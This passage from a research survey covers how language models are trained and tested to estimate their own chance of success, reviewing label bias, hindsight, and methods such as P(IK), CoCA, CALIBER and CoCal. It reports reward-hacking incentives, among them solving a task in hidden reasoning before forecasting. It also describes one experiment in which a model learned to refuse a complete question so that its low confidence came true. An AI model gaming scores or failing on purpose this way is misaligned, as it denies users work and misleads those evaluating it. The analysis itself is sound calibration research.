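The ratings do much better than the outcomes with ridge regression throughout, but the outcomes do better in two of three subjects with logistic regression throughout. The standard logistic routine accepts only categories, so Kale presumably had to round the ratings to 0 or 1, which would remove their advantage. The benefit of the ratings is probably real but depends on keeping them as fractions.

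Kale also reports that the method beats direct training with as few as 25 examples, but that count excludes the supervision behind the ratings, because the first probe had already learned from the full training set. He did not try the models' stated ratings as labels, and these were much less reliable than the probe. On mathematics, the open models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.28 even after they had answered.

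### Filters on the training data

A cleaning step that looks harmless can introduce selection. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state a confidence equal to the agreement among ten of its samples. The preregistered plan included a "modal filter" on the training answers, which presumably kept those that matched the model's most common answer. Nearly all the remaining labels were high, and the experiment failed its preregistered test. Without the filter, the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.774. Answers it rated at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and answers it rated at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. The experimenters removed the filter only after seeing the failure, so the second result is exploratory.

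Dropping whole tasks can still bias a predictor's estimates, though it does less damage than dropping attempts because the labels on the remaining tasks stay correct. Finlay and colleagues trained on 30,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solves at most 70% of the time, which is a sensible way to get a mix of successes and failures. But a predictor can't always tell from a problem's wording whether it would have passed such a filter, so its estimates may be too low on an unfiltered set.

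### Difficulty tags and hindsight bias in people

Some datasets come with difficulty tags, and a developer might convert "easy" into 0.9 and "hard" into 0.2. Whoever wrote the tag usually knew the solution. Psychologists have studied how this knowledge affects judgement since a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had turned out. People who were told an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not it had really happened, and were largely unaware that being told had influenced them. In two further experiments, people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had known.

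Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeating Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto failed to replicate the work in 2024, as did Seda and colleagues in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), who concluded that the 1975 experiment has low replicability. Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who had read an experiment's results thought them more likely to replicate. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists that effect as 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people. The size of the bias also depends on the material. *A Comprehensive Evaluation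 of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work that found different effects for almanac questions, real-world events and case histories.

Difficulty tags are the training labels that best fit the analogy. A setter who has found the trick in a problem must guess how easy the problem looks to a solver who hasn't, and Fischhoff's third experiment suggests the setter will overestimate this. No study seems to have measured this effect for the tags in AI datasets. Another fault is that the tags describe difficulty for people. A long multiplication may be harder for a model than for a person with a pencil, and a question about an obscure treaty may be easier.

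The analogy to hindsight bias fails for verified outcomes, because a checker that compares two numbers has no expectations that the outcome could distort. It also fits self-ratings less well than it seems to. In the example of the 100 tasks, the model rated its answers without being told whether they were correct. Its error was overconfidence, which is different from remembering an outcome as more predictable than it was.

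A rater with ordinary hindsight bias might still produce labels that are right on average. Suppose the rater's honest forecast is 0.3, and learning the result moves it halfway towards 1 after a success and halfway towards 0 after a failure. The labels are then 0.65 and 0.15. With three successes in ten, they average 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, because the two distortions cancel. If success raises the forecast by the same amount but failure has no effect, the average rises to about 0.41. The shift therefore comes from knowing more about success than about failure. Difficulty tags are prone to it because the person who sets a task nearly always knows how it can be done but rarely knows all the ways a solver will fail.

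Telling the rater to forget the solution does not work well to remove hindsight in people, and there is evidence that it does not work on models. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares two models' decisions about loans, promotions and the like with and without the person's race and gender, measuring each decision by the log-odds of "yes" against "no". Mentioning race and gender moved GPT-4.1's decisions by 3.85 on average. Telling the model to ignore the information left it 4.64 away from its blind decisions, and asking what it would have decided if it hadn't known left it 9.24 away. Qwen2.5-7B also moved further from its blind decisions, from 1.34 with no instruction to 2.49 when told to ignore the information and 5.46 when asked what it would have decided without it.

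These experiments concern race and gender, and seeing a task's solution may affect a model differently. Still, they are a reason to distrust any label that comes from asking a model what it would have predicted before it saw the answer. With a model, unlike a person, a developer can avoid the problem by opening a new conversation, showing only the task, and getting the estimate from a copy that has never seen the solution. Zhang and colleagues take a similar precaution when they build their records. Their model writes its reflection and confidence before it sees the grade, and it never sees the lesson from an attempt while it is still judging that attempt.

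### Rewritten tasks and other versions of the model

Hindsight can also enter through the task text, even when the label is correct. Suppose a user reports that an app "sometimes crashes at startup", and a programmer finds the cause and retitles the report "missing check for an empty settings file". A model that attempts the retitled task will have a high success rate, and the label will be accurate for that wording. But new reports arrive with vague descriptions like the first, on which the model does badly, and a predictor trained on the edited text will never have seen them. Pairing the edited text with outcomes from attempts at the original is worse, because the label then describes a different task from the one the predictor reads. Developers can avoid both problems by saving the text as it stood when work began and using that version for the prediction, the attempt and the label.

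A success rate applies to one version of a model, so a predictor trained on a weaker predecessor's outcomes will be too pessimistic. Labels from a newer version will make it too optimistic, and they can also contain hindsight if that version has since trained on the solutions to those tasks.

Old outcomes remain partly useful because the same problems tend to be hard for different versions of a model. When Zhang and colleagues gave one model another model's record on the same tasks, AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. They also warn that as a model improves, its old episodes gradually become "another model's". *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) studies this case by training confidence predictors on labelled attempts by a base model and testing them on attempts by the same model after reinforcement learning. On one dataset of factual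 questions, the old outcomes were useful but not sufficient. Removing the main training term for correctness made the paper's four measures 25% worse on average, and removing a term based on how stable the model's answers are made them 21% worse.

### Hidden reasoning

A model can bring hindsight into its own estimate by solving the task while it is supposed to be predicting its success. Even if the training label is correct, a good score is then weak evidence that the model can forecast from the task alone.

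Training can encourage a model to solve the task before estimating its chance of success. Suppose the success rate is 0.6 and the developer scores the estimate against the outcome of the attempt that follows. A forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, as calculated earlier. A model can get an error near 0 by working out the answer in hidden text, recognising whether it is right, forecasting 1 or 0 accordingly, and then submitting that answer. Reinforcement learning on this score would therefore reward solving first. Scoring against the success rate over separate attempts removes most of the incentive, because a forecast of 0.6 then has no error, while forecasting 1 or 0 based on the private attempt has an expected squared error of 0.24. Some incentive remains if the model is unsure of its success rate, because a private attempt is evidence about that rate.

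Researchers have tried several ways to keep models from solving a task before predicting their success. Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for single-step tasks but allowed reasoning in a test on real software bugs, where a solution takes many tool calls that a model can't run in its hidden reasoning. Kale told models "DO NOT solve the problem" and limited the open models to 32 tokens, though the same prompt asked them to think briefly about the number of steps and possible failures. He lists no such limit for the two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the instruction is the only safeguard for their advance estimates. His probes are safer because they read the activations before the model has written anything.

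For simple recall, no safeguard can fully separate predicting success from solving the problem, because a model has probably retrieved the answer to "What is the capital of France?" by the time it finishes reading the question. The distinction matters more for tasks that take many steps, which a model can't complete just by reading the question.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model to predict its own success in advance, once on its own after-the-fact ratings and once on verified outcomes, and compared the results. Ni and colleagues come nearest, but their hindsight label is agreement between samples. The ratings in Kale's study came from a probe trained on ground-truth labels, and Zhang and colleagues did no training. Finlay and colleagues swapped the labels for estimates made before reasoning with those for estimates made after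 it, but both sets of labels were verified outcomes.

The missing experiment is not difficult to design. It would take one model with fixed settings, hidden reasoning switched off, and several thousand tasks with automatic checks. Separate copies would learn to state their chances from the same task texts and the same number of labels, with only the labels differing:

- the verified outcome of one attempt
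- the model's stated confidence in that attempt, after reading it
- the same ratings, lowered by a constant so that their average equals the overall success rate
- verified outcomes from submitted attempts only
- the model's answer, after seeing its solution, to what it would have predicted beforehand

The test would use new tasks, with each task's success rate measured from about 100 fresh attempts. If the lowered ratings did as well as the verified outcomes, the hindsight in self-ratings would be a constant error that a few graded examples could correct. If they ranked the tasks worse, the shift would vary from task to task, as it does for agreement on 2WikiMultihopQA, and no constant correction could remove it. Measuring the rates for 1,000 test tasks takes 100,000 attempts, which is practical for short mathematics problems but requires a very large amount of compute for agents that work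 for hours.

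## Training a model to state its chances before it answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues used verified outcomes to train models to give an advance estimate of success, which they called P(IK). Later methods differ mainly in that the model writes its estimate as text and the labels come from the same training run that teaches it to solve problems.

### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues considered two ways for the model to give its estimate. It could reply in text to "With what confidence could you answer this question?", choosing a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Or it could use a value head, an extra output on the network that produces a single number instead of a next token. Early experiments with the text version brought no major gains on unfamiliar tasks, so the researchers chose the value head. They read its output at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the whole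 model along with it.

The labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. If 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For an estimate p, the training penalty was −log p on each "I know" copy and −log(1 − p) on each "I don't know" copy. The total, −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p), is smallest at p = 2/3, so training on all 30 copies teaches the model to estimate its success rate on the question.

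A model can have a high success rate on a question it doesn't understand. Owain Evans pointed out to the team that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three quarters of the time if it picked at random. An estimate of 0.75 would then be correct, even if the model didn't know what a composite number is.

The largest model had 52 billion parameters. The team trained one version of it on trivia questions alone, and another on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

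| Test tasks | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, broad training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model's estimates were well calibrated on trivia. On new tasks, its ranking of questions by chance of success was sometimes much more accurate than the estimates themselves. In arithmetic, the trivia-trained model ranked questions very well, but its Brier score (lower is better) was more than four times as high as when the training data included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low estimates for nearly every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 0.5.

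On new tasks, most of the wrong estimates were too low. Broad training improved the estimates on GSM8K but changed them from too low to too high, so a user can't assume that errors on a new kind of task will go in a particular direction. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source text or a useful hint, even though the model was trained on bare questions.

### CoCA puts the estimate first

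P(IK) labels describe the model that produced the 30 answers, so they go out of date if later training makes the model better at solving problems. *Confidence Before Answering* (March 2026) introduced CoCA (Co-optimized Confidence and Answers), which avoids this by training the model to solve problems and state its confidence at the same time, and by measuring its success rate again at every step.

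CoCA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several responses to the same problem with one another. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one problem. Each begins with a number s between 0 and 1, and the reasoning and answer follow.
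2. A checker marks each answer 1 or 0. The share of correct answers in the group, p̂, becomes the target for every s in the group.
3. Each number earns a reward of −(s − p̂)², and each answer earns its mark.
4. The program standardises the two sets of rewards separately, subtracting the group's mean from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
5. The standardised reward for the number changes only the probabilities of the tokens that express the number. The standardised reward for the answer changes only the probabilities of the tokens that come after it.

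Suppose four responses to a problem open with 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two of the four answers are correct. The target is 0.5, so their rewards are −0.16, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01. Training makes the model much more likely to open with 0.6 on this problem, slightly more likely to open with 0.8 and less likely to open with 0.9, regardless of which two answers were correct.

The models (Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters) write the number in about 10 tokens with no hidden reasoning beforehand, so they estimate their chances before they start solving the problem. The table compares CoCA, trained only on mathematics, with the confidence that the original models stated and with a probe on a model trained for correctness alone.

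| Model and tasks | ECE, original model | ECE, probe | ECE, CoCA | AUROC, probe | AUROC, CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 3B, code | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 3B, factual questions | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 7B, mathematics | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 7B, code | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 7B, factual questions | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

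The 7B CoCA model has an average AUROC of 0.71 on mathematics, compared with 0.84 for the probe, but this gap comes from one small test set, AIME 2025. The averages give equal weight to four test sets, two of which contain only 30 problems each. The CoCA model solved a single problem on AIME 2025, so its AUROC of 0.40 there depends entirely on where that problem ranked. Without AIME 2025, the averages are 0.82 for CoCA and 0.79 for the probe.

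CoCA reduced accuracy somewhat. The 7B model solved 47.9% of the mathematics problems on average, compared with 50.2% after training on correctness alone. The drop was much larger for the 1.5B model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where it solved 37.8% instead of 56.7%.

*Confidence Before Answering* also describes a 7B model trained with both rewards applied to the whole response. Compared with that model, using the separate rewards in step 5 raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.74 on code, from 0.50 to 0.66 on GSM8K, and from 0.73 to 0.86 on MATH-500.

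### Low forecasts that come true

A model can make a low forecast of its own success accurate by failing. This happened in another of the CoCA experiments, in which a 7B model was trained first on correctness alone and then on confidence alone. During the second phase, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked to find x so that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and then a request for more context, even though the question was complete and the answer is −2.

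Scoring each estimate against a single outcome can give a model an incentive to refuse to answer. A model that succeeds with probability q and forecasts q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), but it can reduce that error to 0 by refusing to answer and forecasting 0.

Scoring against the group's success rate weakens the incentive to refuse but doesn't remove it, because a model can't predict that rate exactly. If the rate on a problem is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the best forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.09. The model can still bring the error to 0 by forecasting 0 and always refusing to answer.

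An accuracy reward removes the incentive if it is large enough. Suppose a response earns w for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its estimate against the outcome. With an honest estimate, the expected reward is

wq − q(1 − q) = q(q − (1 − w))

and deliberate failure with a forecast of 0 earns 0. With w = 1, the expression is q², so failing on purpose never pays and solving more problems always does. With w = 0.5, it is negative for any q below 0.5. The model would then do better to fail deliberately on every problem that it solves less than half the time.

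RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), by Mehul Damani and colleagues, sets w = 1 and scores an estimate that the model gives after its answer. Later papers use it as a baseline. CoCA instead never applies its confidence reward to the answer tokens, so the model gains nothing directly by deliberately answering wrong.

### CALIBER trains two estimates at once

CALIBER, which Finlay and colleagues at Cohere Labs published in June 2026, requires two estimates in one response. The model writes an advance estimate, then its reasoning and answer, and finally an after-the-fact estimate. During training it writes 32 responses to each problem. The advance estimate should match the share of the 32 answers that are correct, p̂, and the after-the-fact estimate should match the correctness of this particular answer, c. The reward for one response is

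R = c + f + [1 − (s₁ − p̂)²] + [1 − (s₂ − c)²]

where s₁ is the advance estimate, s₂ is the after-the-fact estimate, and f is 1 if the response follows the required format. A badly formatted response earns nothing.

If 24 of the 32 answers are correct, p̂ is 0.75. A response that gives 0.7 before its reasoning and 0.9 at the end then earns 1 + 1 + 0.9975 + 0.99 = 3.9875 if its answer is correct, and 0 + 1 + 0.9975 + 0.19 = 2.1875 if it is wrong.

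A perfect advance estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.7 would have added only 0.0025 to either total, while a correct answer adds 1.8. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so the advance estimate has almost no influence on what the model learns. When Finlay and colleagues used all the rewards from the start, the advance estimates collapsed to a handful of values early in training and never recovered.

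Their remedy is a warm-up that rewards only the advance estimate and the format. It lasts 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7B model and 100 of the 500 for a 30B model. They chose these lengths because the advance estimates consistently covered a wide range by the end of the warm-up. The full reward applies for the remaining steps.

CoCA's separate standardisation deals with the same imbalance. Dividing the confidence rewards by their own standard deviation makes a spread of 0.0025 count as much as a spread of 1.8. That probably explains why CoCA can train both skills from the start without a warm-up.

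The warm-up has its own risk because, like the phase in which the CoCA model learned to refuse, it contains no accuracy reward. CALIBER's format reward requires an answer, but not a correct one. The final accuracies suggest the warm-up did no lasting harm. The 7B model solved 78.0% of test problems, compared with 78.9% after training on correctness alone, and the 30B model solved 81.7%, compared with 83.3%.

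### Why models keep stating the same few numbers

Neither remedy works if every response in a group opens with the same confidence number, because the rewards for that number are identical. Current models are at risk of this. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also came with high confidence.

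Reinforcement learning can only strengthen estimates that the model states during training. Suppose a model puts its chance of solving a problem at 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and at 0.3 in the other 1%, and 0.3 is right. In a group of eight responses, there is a 92% chance that all eight give 0.95, and the group then contains no evidence that 0.3 would be better.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the model states the value i with probability πᵢ, training pushes it towards that value with strength πᵢ(uᵢ − J), where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating i and J is the average reward over all values. In the example, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model said 0.3 half the time, the push would be about 0.11, or 25 times as strong.

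Training can still improve calibration in this situation by lowering the model's usual numbers together. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell, but the model still used few distinct numbers per question and its AUROC did not rise during training. On test problems from eight mathematics benchmarks, however, the trained model's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

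Their solution, CalibSFT, is a stage of ordinary supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It proceeds as follows:

- The original model answers each question 50 times. The confidence label for each response is halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome, 1 or 0.
- Because 61% of these labels are exactly 0 or 1, the training set takes an equal number of responses for each label value.
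- The model learns to state the confidence label on all the responses, but it learns the reasoning only from the correct ones. It can therefore learn to express low confidence without learning to make mistakes.

Adding CalibSFT before RLCR reduced ECE on the mathematics benchmarks from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight benchmarks outside mathematics, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. The stage also helped four other reinforcement learning methods, and average accuracy rose slightly. However, when no reinforcement learning followed, CalibSFT reduced AUROC outside mathematics from 0.66 to 0.61.

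Wang and colleagues define confidence as a number stated after the answer, so these gains are not direct evidence about advance estimates. The same obstacle should apply to advance estimates, since a model that always states 0.95 before answering gives its trainer just as little to compare. The natural label for an advance estimate would be the success rate alone. CALIBER's warm-up has a similar purpose, but it relies on reinforcement learning to find the unusual confidence values.

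### What CALIBER's scores measure

Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, marked "lite", on 1,000 mathematics problems. They used the same problems to pick the best of five checkpoints for each method, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

| Method | Estimate scored | Training target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
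| RLCR | after the answer | this answer's outcome | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | after the answer | group success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | after the answer | average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | in advance | group success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER | after the answer | this answer's outcome | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

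At 7B, CALIBER has an ECE of 0.028, less than half the 0.059 of the best single-estimate baseline, and the highest AUROC. At 30B, the ECEs are close, and RLCR and DCPO-lite both have a slightly higher AUROC than CALIBER. On other subjects, CALIBER usually has the lowest ECE. For example, on the science questions of GPQA, its ECE with the 30B model is 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best baseline.

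These scores measure CALIBER's after-the-fact estimate. They suggest that training a model to make an advance estimate can improve its later one, since RLCR trains the later estimate on the same target and does worse at 7B. But a company deciding whether to give the model a job needs the advance estimate, which these scores don't measure.

CoCA-lite is the only method in the table graded on an estimate made before answering. Its AUROC of 0.508 at 30B is close to guessing, and its low ECE of 0.023 is what a nearly constant forecast near the overall success rate would get. Finlay and colleagues left out CoCA's separate rewards for confidence and answer tokens to keep the comparison uniform, so this result doesn't show that CoCA itself fails in larger models. Earlier CoCA experiments without the separate rewards also gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.53 on GSM8K and code.

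The appendix of the CALIBER paper does contain some information about the advance estimates, in the form of averages for solved and failed attempts.

| Test set | 7B, solved | 7B, failed | 7B, success rate | 30B, solved | 30B, failed | 30B, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.780 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.514 | 0.630 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.570 |
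| GPQA | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.382 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.580 |
| SimpleQA | 0.429 | 0.372 | 0.050 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.049 |

The 7B model's advance estimates were useful on mathematics and trivia. On mathematics, they averaged 0.16 higher for successful attempts than for failed ones, and their overall average of 0.75 was close to the success rate of 0.78.

The 30B model's estimates were much too high on every test set, and nearly the same for solved and failed attempts. On SimpleQA, it forecast about 88% success and got 5% right. Even on mathematics, which it had trained on, it forecast about 93% on average and got 82% right. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the success rate, so the ECE of the advance estimates was at least 0.11, about five times the headline figure of 0.022.

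One possible cause is the training schedule. After its warm-up, the 7B model trained with the full reward for only 100 steps, while the 30B model did so for 400. If the larger rewards outweigh the reward for the advance estimate, the warm-up may have only delayed the collapse in the 30B model. This is a guess, because the two models also differ in architecture and learning rate. Scoring the advance estimates at each checkpoint would test it.

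### The swapped-target test

Finlay and colleagues argue that each estimate needs a target that fits the information the model has when making it. To test this, they trained a version with the targets swapped, so that the advance estimate had to match the outcome of the answer that followed, and the after-the-fact estimate had to match the group's success rate.

On mathematics, the swapped version did about as well as CALIBER at 7B, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028, but worse at 30B, with 0.087 against 0.022. On the other three test sets, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both sizes. On TriviaQA, for instance, CALIBER's ECE at 30B was 0.111, and the swapped version's was 0.256.

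The test can't show what the right target is for an advance estimate, because it changes both targets at once and then measures only the after-the-fact estimate. The change is likely to make that estimate worse. If a model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts, the swapped target trains it to assign 0.75 to every answer to that problem, even one it can identify as wrong.

Replacing the group success rate with a single outcome as the target for the advance estimate should do much less harm. The error decomposition showed that the two have the same average, so the replacement adds noise without changing the estimate the model should give. The noise could still slow training, but that would be a different finding from the one the test seems to support.

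The training schedules also differ. The swapped version trained on answers and after-the-fact estimates for its first 400 steps and on the full reward for only the last 100. CALIBER divided its training in the same proportions at 7B, but at 30B it spent 100 steps on the first stage and 400 on the second. CALIBER's advantage in ECE on mathematics, GPQA and TriviaQA was larger at 30B than at 7B, and the schedule could explain part of that difference. A clean test would change only the target of the advance estimate, keep the schedule and the after-the-fact target fixed, and grade the advance estimate.

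### Training the estimate after the answer

RLCR avoids many of these difficulties because it makes its estimate after the answer, when the reward varies strongly within each group. But it takes more tokens to reach that estimate. In *Confidence Before Answering*, RLCR needed an average of 840 tokens on mathematics problems, and CoCA needed 10. RLCR's AUROC was higher on mathematics (0.85 against 0.73, again with the small AIME sets in the average), but CoCA's was higher on code (0.74 against 0.67) and factual questions (0.70 against 0.67).

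Papers disagree about whether RLCR makes models worse at the tasks. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with RLCR, compared with 63.8% after training on correctness alone. They attribute the loss to interference between the goals of correctness and calibration, since the combined reward acts on every token.

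Applying the reward to every token can't be the whole explanation, because Finlay and colleagues also did this and their 7B model lost only 0.3 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was about one point higher with RLCR than without it. The version that lost ten points also had to write out reasoning about its uncertainty before giving a number, which may have contributed to the loss.

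### A separate predictor

To rule out interference, Ni and colleagues propose CoCal (Companion Confidence Calibration), which leaves the language model's training unchanged and trains a small separate network, the companion, to predict success from the model's activations. The companion learns from answers the model already writes during reinforcement learning (245,760 in the main experiment), so it needs no extra sampling, and training it takes about 15 seconds.

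Because the companion has its own parameters, its errors never change how the language model answers, and the model can't learn to answer wrongly to match a low forecast. But the companion requires access to the model's activations, and the model itself doesn't get better at stating its chances.

The main version of CoCal reads the activations after the answer. With Qwen3-8B, it had an average AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096 on the five mathematics benchmarks, slightly better than RLCR's 0.857 and 0.105. A companion trained on an equal number of fresh answers from the finished model had a lower AUROC of 0.872.

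This is a little surprising, because a success rate measured on an earlier version of a model can go out of date. But an answer that was wrong at training step 10 is still wrong at step 120, so a predictor that judges answers after seeing them can learn from early mistakes that the finished model rarely makes.

Ni and colleagues also tested a version that makes its estimate before the model answers. It uses the activations at the last token of the question and is trained to predict the share of eight answers that were correct. Its AUROC was 0.785 on mathematics and 0.650 on factual questions, with ECEs of 0.124 and 0.268. These results were weaker than those of the after-the-fact versions, but the estimate was ready in 25 to 44 milliseconds. On the same simple setup, an after-the-fact estimate took one to four minutes on average, depending on the benchmark, because the model had to finish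 its answer first.

### Forecasting each action

An agent could also make a forecast at each step of its work. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, train agents to do this without giving any reward for accurate forecasts. After the agent has chosen an action, but before anything reveals how it turned out, the same model predicts success, failure or "uncertain". A checker or a judge model then determines the outcome. If the prediction was wrong, the action counts as a surprise, and training gives it extra weight:

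weighted loss = (1 + α × surprise) × ordinary loss

Here surprise is 1 or 0, and α sets the extra weight. With α = 1, a surprising action counts twice. An "uncertain" prediction doesn't count as a surprise.

The forecast isn't always an advance estimate in the sense used here. On single-turn tasks, the action is the complete answer, so the prediction comes after the answer. In a longer conversation, the agent predicts whether its next reply will succeed, not whether it will complete the whole task. Such a forecast can't help anyone decide whether to assign the task, but it could let an agent stop before a risky step, such as deleting files.

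On science questions, Zhang and colleagues measured how often an answer was wrong when the model had predicted success. At the end of training, this rate was 34.2% with ordinary training and 20.9% with surprise weighting (α = 0.5). Average accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary training and 65.7% with surprise weighting. Giving the same extra weight to randomly chosen answers left the rate at 33.3%, so the benefit depended on which answers got the weight. Giving it to all wrong answers lowered the rate to 25.0%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the forecasts.

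The rate also fell from 75.3% to 34.2% during ordinary training, but some of that drop does not require better self-knowledge. If a model always predicts success, the rate equals its share of wrong answers, which shrinks as it learns the subject.

In conversations with a simulated user, the share of correct predictions rose from 83.5% to 87.8% with α = 1. With α = 2, the agent predicted failure almost every time. Only 2.5% of its very few predicted successes failed, the lowest rate for that training method. Overall, 84.0% of its predictions were correct, presumably because the judge counted most of its replies as failures.

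## How accurate advance estimates are in current models

Most models in everyday use have not been specifically trained to predict their own success. When researchers ask such a model to estimate its chances of solving a task, the estimate is usually too high, though these estimates often give some information about which tasks the model will solve.

### Forecasts on 1,140 programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues took the jobs for their contractor experiment from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks. In a simpler experiment, they asked models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) how likely they were to solve each task in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the problem yet, warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to a very costly mistake, and allowed only a percentage in reply. Each model then attempted every task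 separately.

Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four capability tests. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were neither less overconfident nor better at ranking. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability, and AUROC tended to rise. But AUROC started low in that family, and most Claude models still ranked the tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Claude trend is also based on only a handful of models.

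Nobody gave these tasks to people, so it is hard to say how much better a good forecaster would have done. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models distinguished their likely successes from likely failures about as well as people did, or better. The AUROCs in that work were similar to those on the programming tasks.

The models also had to forecast without hidden reasoning, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Any disadvantage was probably not large, since reasoning models did no better than the others in a third experiment in which they could reason.

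### Nine contracts in a row

For the contractor experiment, Barkan and colleagues needed jobs on which every model had even odds. They collected the 271 tasks that all the models had solved and the 193 that all had failed. Nine jobs, each solvable or not, make 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences, and they filled each sequence with random tasks from the two sets. Every model worked through all 512, with small substitutions for two models released later. It had access to its earlier decisions, code, results and running profit, and they prompted it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

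All the models still forecast more than 50% success on the ninth contract, but some had begun to decline many more offers. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but the model kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made about zero profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

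A model can earn more by declining more jobs, even if it gets no better at telling which ones it can solve. If it accepts a fraction a of the jobs it can solve and a fraction b of those it can't, its average profit per offer is (a − b) / 2 dollars. If it accepts every job, both fractions are 1 and the profit is 0, however good its forecasts are.

Suppose a model accepts any job it rates above 0.8, and gives these forecasts for ten jobs:

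| | Forecasts at first | Forecasts after some failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five jobs it can solve | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Five jobs it can't solve | 0.95, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Average forecast | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jobs accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Profit | $0 | $2 |

The model has lowered every forecast by 0.1. The order is unchanged and the average is still far above the true 0.5, but six forecasts are now below the threshold, and four of those six jobs would have failed. If the model had declined jobs at random, a and b would have fallen together and the expected profit would have stayed at 0. The ranking was therefore already valuable, but overconfidence had kept the model from using it.

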